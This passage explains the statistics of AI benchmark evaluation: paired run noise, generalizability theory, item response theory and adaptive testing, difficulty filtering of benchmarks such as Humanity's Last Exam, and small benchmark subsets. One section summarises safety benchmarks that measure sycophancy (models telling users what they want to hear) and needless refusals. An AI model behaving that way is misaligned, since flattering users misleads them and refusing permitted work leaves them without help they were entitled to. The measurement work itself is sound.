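Wang also found that paired prediction noise is usually larger than paired data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. For two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-Bench-Verified, the ratio was about one to six. With one answer per problem, the gap between these two runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level. Averaging the results over five consecutive stages of training increased the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

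Zhou and colleagues found that data noise was the larger part, but they split the variance of a single model's score, and pairing removes much of the data noise from the difference between two models. In their median model, about 74% of the variance in single results lay between problems. If the expected scores of two such models had a correlation above about 0.66, prediction noise would be the larger part of the difference between them. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature of 0.3, whereas Wang found prediction noise to be larger mainly at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. An evaluator who wants to know how well one model does on new problems should therefore mostly add items, but one comparing two similar models on an existing benchmark may gain a lot from repeated runs.

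### What a paired comparison leaves open

Averaging over many runs can show precisely that B is better than A on the items in the benchmark. Whether B would also be better on new items depends on the remaining data noise, which is small only if B's lead is fairly even across items.

Let C be the model that the two laboratories in the previous section wrongly ranked below A. Like B, it has a true score of 73%. But C's advantage over A comes entirely from the hard tasks, so its lead depends heavily on how many hard tasks are in the sample. With 100 tasks and unlimited runs, the smallest significant gap between A and C is about 3.7 points, compared with 0.9 for A and B. The test would therefore often fail to detect C's true lead of 3 points, and only more tasks would help.

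Pairing can't correct a faulty frame either, and would only have made the two laboratories more confident in their wrong ranking. Wang's figures also omit the correction for clustered questions, so they may understate the data noise on benchmarks with many questions about the same text.

The average over many runs may also differ from what the user cares about. Wang gives the example of a model that solves every problem with probability 0.1, and another that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has a higher average, 50% against 10%. But if the user can check answers automatically and let the model try again, as with formal proofs, the first model will eventually solve every problem, while the second will never solve more than half.

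With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If one model solves each question with probability 0.60 and another with probability 0.61, averaging over more runs will eventually show the difference, so the evaluator also has to decide how large a difference matters.

### Prompts, judges and scaffolds

A score also depends on the wording of the prompt and, in some tests, on the judge. For agents, it also depends on the *scaffold*, the software around a model that may give it tools or divide a task among several copies of it. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, extends the split between data noise and prediction noise to any number of sources of variation.

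Each source of variation, such as the prompts or the judges, is a *facet*. The evaluator first runs a *G-study*, testing the models under many combinations of conditions to estimate a *variance component* for each facet and each interaction. For example, the component for the interaction between models and prompts is large if some prompts suit some models better than others. In a *D-study*, the evaluator then uses the components to project how reliable the scores would be with a different number of prompts, judges or runs.

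For a study that compares models using $n_s$ scaffolds and $n_b$ benchmarks, the reliability is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{ms}^2/n_s + \sigma_{mb}^2/n_b + \sigma_{msb}^2/(n_s n_b)}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between the models' overall averages, $\sigma_{ms}^2$ and $\sigma_{mb}^2$ are the variances due to the interactions of models with scaffolds and with benchmarks, and $\sigma_{msb}^2$ is the remaining variance. $G$ is 1 if other scaffolds and benchmarks would give the same differences between models, and 0 if the differences come entirely from the scaffolds and benchmarks used. A benchmark that is equally hard for all models doesn't lower $G$, because it leaves those differences unchanged.

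Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the method with simulated data in which three language models mark 120 texts by learners of English. The scores should tell the texts apart, so the marking models are a facet, like judges. With one prompt and one marking model, repeated runs agreed closely (between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect), but reliability was only 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78. Four runs spread over two prompts and two marking models raised it to 0.88, because they also averaged out disagreements between prompts and between models.

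The largest source of noise differs from one real benchmark to another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied a similar analysis to two of them. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 3%. Based on a D-study, Messing therefore recommended adding questions first and varying the prompt only after the available questions ran out. Asking each question three times instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same budget.

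On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing had three judge models rate 141 responses. Differences between the judges' average ratings made up 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses made up another 16.7%. Moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design with eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the design with one prompt and one judge, and would reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

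### Reliability across whole benchmarks

Benchmarks can also be a facet if an evaluator averages several of them into one score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers.

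The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in these answers overall, but it had large effects in opposite directions on some models. One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts for several copies of the model and then combines their answers. On the sycophancy benchmark, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

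Gringras then asked whether the models' differences in average safety would hold with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The G-study used the average scores of five models, because the sixth had no valid results on sycophancy. The interaction between models and benchmarks made up about 59% of the random variance, so a model's standing depended heavily on the benchmark. More questions per benchmark would not remove this interaction, because the formula divides $\sigma_{mb}^2$ by the number of benchmarks, which was four.

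The estimated reliability of the combined score was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Five models were too few to determine whether the combined score was useless for comparing models or quite good. The estimate also depended on the choice of data. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before Gringras made any exclusions. In the D-study, the projected reliability was only 0.51 even with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, though the uncertainty in the underlying components carries over to this projection.

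Gringras concludes that a single safety score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. This follows if the four benchmarks are a sample from a wider set of safety tests, which is how the G-study treated them. Someone who cares only about these four could treat them as fixed. The interaction between models and benchmarks would then be part of what the average is meant to measure, which would raise its reliability, but the score would no longer support a claim about safety in general.

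## Choosing items by difficulty

Suppose ten models take a test of 100 questions. All ten solve the same 60 questions and fail the same 20. Their ranking then depends only on the remaining 20 questions, which some models solved and others failed. An evaluator who knew which 20 these were could drop the other 80 and still get the same ranking.

The scores would change, though. A model that solves ten of the 20 scores 70% on the full test and 50% on the short one. A company that wants to know what share of its customers' requests a model can handle needs the routine requests in the sample, even if every model handles them. Choosing items by difficulty therefore makes it possible to tell models apart with fewer items, but the unadjusted score no longer estimates performance on the original population.

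### Item response theory

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, gives each item a curve showing how the chance of a correct answer rises with the test taker's ability. In the three-parameter version, the chance is

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test taker's *ability* and $b$ is the item's *difficulty*, measured on the same scale. The *discrimination* $a$ sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability near $b$. The *guessing* parameter $c$ is the chance that a very weak test taker gets the item right, which would be about 0.25 for a question with four options. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so statisticians often set the average ability in a reference group to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

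If guessing never succeeds, $c$ is 0 and the curve has two parameters. A test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty solves it half the time. The invented population fits this version. If the model has an ability of 0 and every task has a discrimination of 1, difficulties of −2.2, 0 and 2.2 give the usual chances of success of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

The *information* in an item measures how much one answer helps to pin down the test taker's ability. In the two-parameter version it is

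$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is the variance of the result. It is small when the result is almost certain in advance, and the evaluator then learns little from seeing the expected answer. The factor $a^2$ appears because a steeper curve turns a small difference in ability into a larger difference in the chance of success.

An item with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25 units of information if the model solves it half the time, and 0.09 if the model solves it 90% of the time. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so 100 items that the model solves half the time give a standard error of 0.2. It would take about 278 items that the model solves 90% of the time to get the same precision.

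Guessing reduces the information further. The three-parameter formula is

$$I = a^2\left(\frac{P-c}{1-c}\right)^2\frac{1-P}{P}$$

On a four-option question whose difficulty matches the test taker's ability, the chance of a correct answer is 62.5% and the information is $0.15a^2$. That is 40% less than for an open question of the same difficulty and discrimination, because some correct answers are lucky guesses.

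### An adaptive test

The most informative items depend on the ability that the test is trying to measure. An *adaptive test* deals with this by updating its estimate after every answer. Suppose an evaluator has items at every level of difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, and assumes at the start that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0, and the test might continue like this:

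| Item | Difficulty | Result | New estimate of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | solved | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.4 | solved | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.7 | failed | 0.44 |

After each result, the program finds the ability that best fits the starting assumption and all the answers so far. It then picks the unused item that gives the most information at that ability, which here is the item with the closest difficulty. The fourth item would therefore have a difficulty of 0.4. The test ends after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough.

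In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to follow language models through their initial training. They fitted two-parameter curves to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks: ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 stages of its training.

The researchers compared three methods to separate the effect of the ability scale from that of adaptive selection. The first reported accuracy on a random subset of items, the second estimated ability from a random subset, and the third was the full adaptive test.

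They measured validity by checking whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its accuracy rank on another benchmark of the same general skill, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. They measured variance by adding up the size of each change in a score from one training stage to the next and dividing by the overall change. Lower figures are better for both.

| Items per benchmark | Rank distance: accuracy, random items | Rank distance: ability, random items | Rank distance: adaptive test | Variation: accuracy, random items | Variation: ability, random items | Variation: adaptive test |
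|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in validity came from estimating ability instead of accuracy. With 100 or more items, the steadier training curves came almost entirely from adaptive selection. Using the theory only to choose a fixed subset did not make the curves steadier. With tinyBenchmarks, which chooses items this way, the curves for 100-item sets varied more (30.5) than those for random sets of the same size.

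The adaptive test also avoided most mislabelled questions. A 100-item test drawn at random from MMLU contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive test. When a question's answer key is wrong, better models are no more likely to be marked correct, so its fitted discrimination is low and the program rarely picks it.

The validity result shows only that the ability estimates agree better with another benchmark of the same type. They may not predict performance on real work any better.

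### Ability is not accuracy

An adaptive test would give the model from the invented population almost only medium tasks, and the model would solve about half of them. A stronger model would get harder tasks and might also solve about half. The plain score therefore can't show which model is stronger, so an adaptive test reports the ability estimate instead.

Ability can be converted back into accuracy by averaging the curves over the target distribution:

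$$\hat{\Phi} = \sum_{i \in M} p_i \, P_i(\hat{\theta})$$

For an estimated ability of 0, this gives the correct figure of 70%. But the model may never have attempted an easy task. Its 0.9 chance of solving one comes from the curve, so the estimate will be wrong if the curve doesn't fit this model.

*Active testing* also favours informative items, but it estimates accuracy without relying on the curves. The evaluator draws items at random with unequal chances, then corrects for the unequal chances with Horvitz-Thompson weights. Suppose the evaluator makes 100 draws from the invented population, with each task's chance proportional to its information. On average, about 39 draws are easy tasks, 54 are medium and 7 are hard, and the unweighted score averages 63%. Weighting brings the average back to 70%, even if the evaluator has misjudged the tasks' difficulties.

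But the standard error is 6.6 points, larger than the 4.6 points of a simple random sample, because the easy and hard tasks get large weights. Stratified sampling with about the same mix would reduce it to 3.7 points, no better than proportional allocation. The best items for measuring ability differ from the best items for measuring average performance, because an item's value for estimating the average also depends on how much of the population it represents. An evaluator who wants to measure average performance should choose the selection probabilities for that purpose, as Liu and colleagues did with their approximate Neyman allocation.

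### Where the curves go wrong

The curves are based on the assumption that one number describes a model's ability. This assumption fails for model C, which the two laboratories wrongly ranked below the usual model A. C solves 85% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 70% of hard ones. No single ability fits these figures, because a model that solves half of the medium tasks should do worse on the hard ones. An adaptive test would usually give A and C mostly medium tasks, and both would solve half of them. The test would therefore produce the same ability estimate for both and predict 70% accuracy, although C's true score is 73% and C is seven times as likely as A to solve a hard task.

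Recent models seem to differ in more than one ability too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran them on HLE-Diamond, a set of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but Opus scored 58% on the knowledge half and Astra 50%. The gap between the models is 8 points wider on knowledge than on reasoning, which is only about two standard errors if the models' errors are unrelated, so it could be chance. If the difference is real, an adaptive test that happened to choose mostly reasoning questions would miss it.

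Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate set of curves for each benchmark. They also tried estimating several abilities instead of one, but this gave worse results. A single ability estimate may therefore be enough for tracking models in training, which tend to improve at many things at once, even if it misses differences between finished models.

The difficulty estimates also come from older models. Items that none of these models solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty, because the results don't show which of them are harder. A much stronger model would quickly reach these items, and the program would then have no way to choose between them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the curves regularly with newer models. Refitting also helps when a new skill changes which items are hard. For example, long multiplication is difficult for a model that works only in text but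 trivial for one that can run code.

The last assumption is that items are independent once ability is known. Two questions that need the same obscure theorem violate it, because a model that knows the theorem will do better than expected on both. Suppose there are $n$ items, each with information $I$, and the parts of the results that ability does not explain have an average correlation of $r$. The total information is then roughly

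$$\frac{nI}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The denominator is the design effect from cluster sampling, applied to the whole benchmark. Even a correlation of 0.001 halves the information in 1,000 items, and adding more items could never provide more information than 1,000 independent items would. A correlation this small is also hard to measure, because the noise in an estimate from a few hundred items can be as large as the correlation. If an adaptive test doesn't account for this correlation, its standard error will be too small and it may stop too early.

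### Keeping only the items that models fail

Many benchmark authors use the cruder rule of running current models on the candidate items and keeping the ones that the models fail. This removes items that are too easy to be useful, but it also favors items that the models failed by chance.

Suppose an evaluator runs the usual model once on all 10,000 invented tasks, keeps the tasks the model fails, and runs it on those again.

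| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Failed on the first run | Solved on the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6,000 | 600 | 540 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 900 | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,380 |

The model's recorded score on the 3,000 tasks is 0% because they were chosen from the tasks it failed. On a second run, the same model is expected to solve 1,380 of them, or 46%. Most of its failures on easy tasks were due to chance, and such failures seldom recur on the same task.

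Real models also fail tasks they can usually solve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and closely related questions.

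Requiring more failures makes the filter stricter. If the evaluator keeps only the tasks that the model fails five times in a row, about 680 remain, nearly all of them medium or hard, and the model would solve about 15% of them on a sixth run. Using several different models has a similar effect if the same tasks are hard for all of them.

A filter can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a new model solves easy, medium and hard tasks with probabilities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.3. Its true score is 81%, 11 points above the old model's. On the 3,000 tasks that the old model failed once, the new model is expected to score 63%. Compared with the old model's recorded 0%, this is a gain of 63 points, but 46 of them come from the old model's bad luck in the first run. Rerunning the old model removes those 46 points. The remaining 17-point gain is real, but it is larger than the gain on the full population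 because the filter kept few of the easy tasks, on which both models do well.

Keeping only tasks that a model fails also raises the share of faulty tasks. A model that correctly solves a task with a wrong answer key will be marked wrong every time. If 1% of the original tasks have wrong keys, they would make up about 3% of the filtered set when the filter requires one failure and 13% when it requires five. A stricter filter therefore keeps fewer tasks that the model failed by chance, but a larger share of the tasks it keeps are faulty.

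Filters can instead remove the items that models always solve. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that each of seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Chance affects this kind of filter much less, because a question that each model solves 90% of the time would have only about a 2.5% chance of being solved in all 35 attempts.

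GPT-6 Astra got 72% on the remaining 40 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 61%. If both models solved all 30 dropped questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, and the lead would be 6 points instead of 11. The larger lead on the hard subset is useful for separating the models, but it is misleading as a measure of how much more physics GPT-6 Astra can do.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known filtered benchmark is probably Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in early 2025. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. People reviewed a question with an exact answer only if several leading models had all got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models together had done no better than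 chance.

Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed this test. Reviewers reduced these to 2,700 public questions and a private set. The organisers later removed questions that contained errors or that a model could answer only by searching the web, replaced some of them, and fixed the public set at 2,500.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) and reported a best score of 8.0% on the full set, from OpenAI's o1. They acknowledge that low scores are "partially by design" and attribute the above-zero scores to noise in the models' answers, the same effect that raised the invented model's score from 0% to 46%. The effect was much smaller on HLE, so most of its questions must have been too hard for the models of the time, or faulty.

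In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Lucky reruns can't explain the rise from o1's 8%, because that score already includes them. But Fable 5.2 used tools and o1 did not, which may account for part of the rise. The Scale Labs leaderboard allows a cleaner comparison, because Scale Labs tests models on all 2,500 questions with a standard procedure. Its top score is 54.8% (±1.9 points), about 47 points above o1's.

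This gain is real for these questions, but the filter makes it larger than it would be on expert questions in general. About 57,000 of the 70,000 submissions failed the difficulty test, mostly because some model could already answer them. As a rough estimate, if o1 and the new leader could both answer all of these, and the final questions are typical of the 13,000 that passed, o1 would score about 83% on all the submissions and the new leader about 92%, a gain of 9 points instead of 47. The true gain on the submissions was probably larger than 9 points, because no single model of the time is likely to have answered every rejected question, but it would still be much smaller than the gain on the benchmark.

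The scores may also have risen because the questions and answers have been public since 2025 and could have entered the training data. The organisers kept the private set to check for this, but Scale Labs does not report scores on it.

### Faulty questions and HLE-Diamond

HLE contains many faulty questions, as one would expect after strict filtering. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts checked all 2,500 questions with help from models. They accepted only 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong.

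These faults limit scores less than the counts suggest. If Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% is for the original 2,500 questions, the model matched the answer key on about 1,855 of them, which must include at least 498 that Zhai and colleagues later revised. Perhaps many of the revisions left the answer unchanged, or the model had learned some of the published answers, including wrong ones.

Removing faulty items can introduce a new selection effect. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit several benchmarks. To save work on the 202 physics questions from HLE, they audited only those that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. After they excluded the faulty ones, 116 of the 202 questions remained, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

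The model solved about 96 of the original 202 questions on average and about 91 of the remaining 116, so its score rose because the total shrank. If the excluded questions were faulty, the higher score is fairer. But the audit would have missed any faulty question on which the model happened to match the answer key, so 78.7% is somewhat too high.

The audit may also have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol over its rivals, because the physicists did not examine questions that only the other models failed. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.0. Ansari and colleagues could check whether the audit caused this by having the physicists review a random sample of the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol solved.

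In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an organiser of HLE, released a version of HLE-Rolling, a continually updated copy of the benchmark, that replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. The same model would score lower after this change.

HLE-Diamond is a refined version of HLE with 1,000 questions, also from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its questions are split equally between reasoning and knowledge. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. If there were three reasoning questions for every knowledge question, the same accuracy on each type would give Opus 73% and Astra 71%.

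The 68% and 74.2% scores can't be used to compare the two models. Artificial Analysis gives models one attempt at each HLE-Diamond question and no tools, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, whereas Fable 5.2 had tools and faced a different set of questions. The difference between 8% and 68% doesn't measure progress since early 2025 either, because some of it would come from replacing or removing faulty questions, and some from any change in difficulty when the organisers chose the 1,000 questions. Running o1 on HLE-Diamond under the same conditions would show how much of the 60-point difference remains.

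## Small subsets that replace a full benchmark

Running a full benchmark can take a lot of computing time. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives the example of a model with 176 billion parameters that needed 4,200 GPU hours on HELM, a large collection of language tasks. A developer who wants a score at every stage of training would have to repeat the evaluation many times. Researchers have therefore looked for small subsets that give nearly the same results as the full benchmark.

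The population here is the full benchmark, so a subset's score estimates accuracy on that benchmark. If the benchmark represents some wider population poorly, a subset that reproduces its score perfectly will represent that population just as poorly. Many older models have already attempted every item, which gives evaluators information that survey statisticians seldom have. The results of these *source models* can guide the choice of a subset and the estimate made from it.

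### How the main methods work

Anchor Points, a method from 2024, groups items on which the same source models do well. For every pair of items, it calculates the correlation, across source models, between the probabilities the models gave to the correct answers. It then divides the benchmark into as many clusters as the subset should have items and picks each cluster's *medoid*, the item that correlates best with the others in the cluster. A new model attempts only the medoids, and each result counts in proportion to the size of its cluster. If the invented population fell into three clusters that matched its difficulty levels, a new model would attempt one easy, one medium and one hard task, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

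The tinyBenchmarks method also clusters items, but it first fits item response curves to the source models' results and describes each item by its curve's parameters. It then picks the item nearest the centre of each cluster. Its usual estimate of the full score mixes the cluster-weighted score on the chosen items with a second figure, which uses the curves to predict the new model's results on the items it did not attempt.

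Regression skips the clusters and learns the relation between subset and full score directly. Each source model provides one example, consisting of its results $x_1, \dots, x_n$ on the $n$ items of the subset and its score on the full benchmark. The prediction for a new model is

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

*Ridge regression* chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors on the source models plus a penalty proportional to $\sum w_i^2$. The penalty is necessary because there are often fewer source models than items in the subset. Many sets of weights would then fit the source models perfectly, but most of them would predict badly for a new model. The subset can be drawn at random.

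Some methods need no source models because they use only the text of the items. These include the two methods described earlier that choose diverse or dissimilar items, by Yao and colleagues and by Kjorvezir and colleagues. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested both methods and two others on 12 text benchmarks. With 20% of the items, the errors were often much larger than those of a random subset.

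This conflicts with the good results Yao and colleagues reported for their own method. Ling and colleagues may have gotten different results because, unlike Yao and colleagues, they used the prompts without the correct answers and tuned the method without any model results.

### Three tests of a subset

To test a subset, researchers take models with complete results, treat some of them as new, and compare those models' results on the subset with their results on the full benchmark. The simplest measure is the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between a model's score estimated from the subset and its full score.

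Many users care more about the order of the models, which *rank correlation* measures. Kendall's version is

$$\tau = 1 - 2 \times \text{share of model pairs in the wrong order}$$

so a correlation of 0.74 means that the subset puts 13% of the pairs in the wrong order.

These two measures can give very different impressions of the same subset. Suppose a subset of 100 tasks from the invented population has 70 easy, 25 medium and 5 hard tasks. The table shows the expected scores of the three models from earlier sections: A, the usual model; B, which is slightly better on medium tasks; and C, which is much better on hard ones.

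| Model | True score | Expected score on the subset | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| B | 73% | 78.5% | 5.5 points |
| C | 73% | 75.5% | 2.5 points |

The mean absolute error is large, at 4.7 points. B's lead over A is still almost right, because the subset overestimates both scores by similar amounts. C has the smallest error of the three, but it scores below A on the subset and above A on the full benchmark.

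Rank correlation would register that mistake, but it lumps together pairs of models that are hard to separate and pairs that are easy. If the models' scores are widely spread, the correlation will be high even if the subset can't separate any two similar models. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) therefore proposed a third test in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* They group all pairs of new models by the gap between their scores on the full benchmark, in steps of half a point, and calculate how often the subset puts the better model ahead at each gap. The test's result is the smallest gap at which this happens at least 80% of the time, a threshold taken from the convention for statistical power.

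With 10 items chosen by Anchor Points, the rank correlation was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and 0.43 on GPQA. The smallest reliable gap between two models was about 6 points on both benchmarks. Someone could therefore have used either subset to compare models 8 points apart, though they couldn't have known this from the correlations alone.

### How small a gap a subset can detect

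Yauney and colleagues applied the new test to MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, using public results from several hundred open models. In each of 50 trials, they randomly picked 300 source models and 50 others to treat as new, and split the benchmark's items in half. They chose subsets from one half and used the other to check whether the results carried over to fresh items. They tried Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks, stratified sampling by the source models' confidence, two kinds of random sampling, and a method that selects diverse items.

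With 10 items, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. Anchor Points performed much better than the other methods at this size. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20.

Ranking models with 10 items is difficult partly because a plain score can take only 11 values, so two models often tie, and a tie counts as a failure in this test. Anchor Points largely avoids ties because it averages the probabilities that a model gives to the correct answers, which carry more information than whether each answer was right or wrong.

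The advantage of choosing items carefully shrank as the subsets grew. On MMLU-Pro with 50 items, the smallest gap at which two models could be reliably ordered was 6.6 points for random sampling, 5.2 for tinyBenchmarks and 4.1 for Anchor Points. With 100 items, it was 4.4 for random sampling and 3.7 for the other two methods. From about 250 items, random sampling was competitive on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could order models about 2 points apart. On GPQA, which has only 448 items, this happened at 200.

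A subset that can reliably rank only models at least 5 points apart may be good enough for a mixed collection of models, but models of the same size tend to have similar scores. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. Most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs were at most 5 points apart. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank two models reliably, so the researchers conclude that about half of the pairs are unlikely to keep the order they have on the full benchmark.

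"Unlikely" is a little strong, since a pair just below the threshold would still be ranked correctly almost 80% of the time. But an evaluator with only the subset's results can't tell which comparisons are wrong. Even with 1,000 items, the threshold for most methods was 2 points, and 21% of the pairs differed by 2 points or less.

A small subset may still identify the best model in such a group. With 25 items, about two thirds of the top model's comparisons were above the threshold, compared with one third for a model in the middle. The subset can therefore place the top model correctly but misorder the models below it, and a developer who checks only whether the top model is the same will overrate the subset.

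The subsets generalized fairly well to items that Yauney and colleagues had held back. When they chose a subset from a whole benchmark, the smallest reliable gap rose by half a point at most, except on the much smaller GPQA. When they chose a separate subset for each subject in MMLU-Pro, it rose by about 1.1 points on average for most methods and 0.4 for Anchor Points. Adding source models helped much less than adding items.

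### Predicting the full score

Zhang and colleagues concentrated on the error in the score, comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models on each. Each method had the results of a set of source models on every item, but the results of a new model on only 50. In one experiment, the researchers randomly chose three quarters of the models as source models. In the other, the source models were the weaker half and the new models were the top 30%, which is closer to testing a new release.

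The table gives the mean absolute error for six of the methods, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Method, 50 items | New models similar to the source models | New models stronger than the source models |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset, plain average | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Random subset, regression | 2.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 points | 12.8 points |
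| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 points | 5.6 points |
| Random subset, corrected predictions | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

For similar models, a random subset with regression did better than the more elaborate Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks methods. Picking the most predictive of 10,000 random subsets added little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from learning to predict the full score, and that the choice of items matters little.

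The same regression was nearly three times as bad as the plain average for stronger models. A simplified example shows one reason. Suppose the source models' full scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a random subset of 50 items has a standard error of 7.1 points. A model with a high subset score has probably been lucky, so the best prediction moves only part of the way from 50% towards that score. The right fraction is

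$$\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + 0.071^2} \approx \frac{2}{3}$$

For models like the source models, the regression reduces the typical error from 7.1 to 5.8 points. But if a new model scored 80% on the full benchmark, the regression would predict 70% on average, because it removes a third of the model's lead over the source models' average to correct for luck.

Luck matters less in a larger subset, but the regression's error on stronger models was still 11.1 points with 200 items. The weights of individual items are probably part of the cause. If every source model failed an item, the regression has no data on how solving it relates to the full benchmark score, and the penalty sets its weight to zero. If a new model solves many such items, that doesn't raise its predicted score.

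The method in the last row of the table avoids this. It uses each new model's 50 results to learn how well the source models' results on an item predict the new model's result, then corrects these predictions with the 50 actual results. Zhang and colleagues call the method augmented inverse propensity weighting, but their formula simplifies to the difference estimator from the section on sampling policies. The correction makes the method safer, but the gain is smaller. For stronger models, its error was 12.6% lower than the plain average's with 50 items and only 2.3% lower with 200.

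### Errors that all models share

An evaluator usually draws a random subset once, perhaps publishes it, and then runs every new model on the same items. If the subset happens to contain too many easy items, nearly every model will score too high. Ling and colleagues calculate how large this shared error is likely to be.

Let the benchmark have $N$ items, of which a random subset contains $k$. If a model's results on the items have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of its subset score is $c(k)\,\sigma$, where

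$$c(k) = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}$$

This is the usual square-root law with the finite population correction included. Now suppose $M$ models attempt the same subset, and the results of any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$ across the benchmark. The errors in their subset scores then have the same correlation. The *common shift* is the average of these $M$ errors. Its variance contains $M$ variances of $c(k)^2\sigma^2$ and $M(M-1)$ covariances of $\rho\,c(k)^2\sigma^2$, all divided by $M^2$. Its standard deviation is therefore

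$$s = c(k)\,\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

With 100 of 1,000 items, $c(k)$ is about 0.095. If $\sigma$ is 0.45, each model's standard error is 4.3 points. If $\rho$ is 0.4 and there are many models, the second term under the root is close to zero and the common shift is typically 0.095 × 0.45 × √0.4, or about 2.7 points.

If the models' results were unrelated, their errors would cancel in the average and the shift would approach zero. Ling and colleagues attribute the correlation to current models' similar designs and overlapping training data, which make them fail on the same items. Testing another hundred models on the same subset would not remove the shift.

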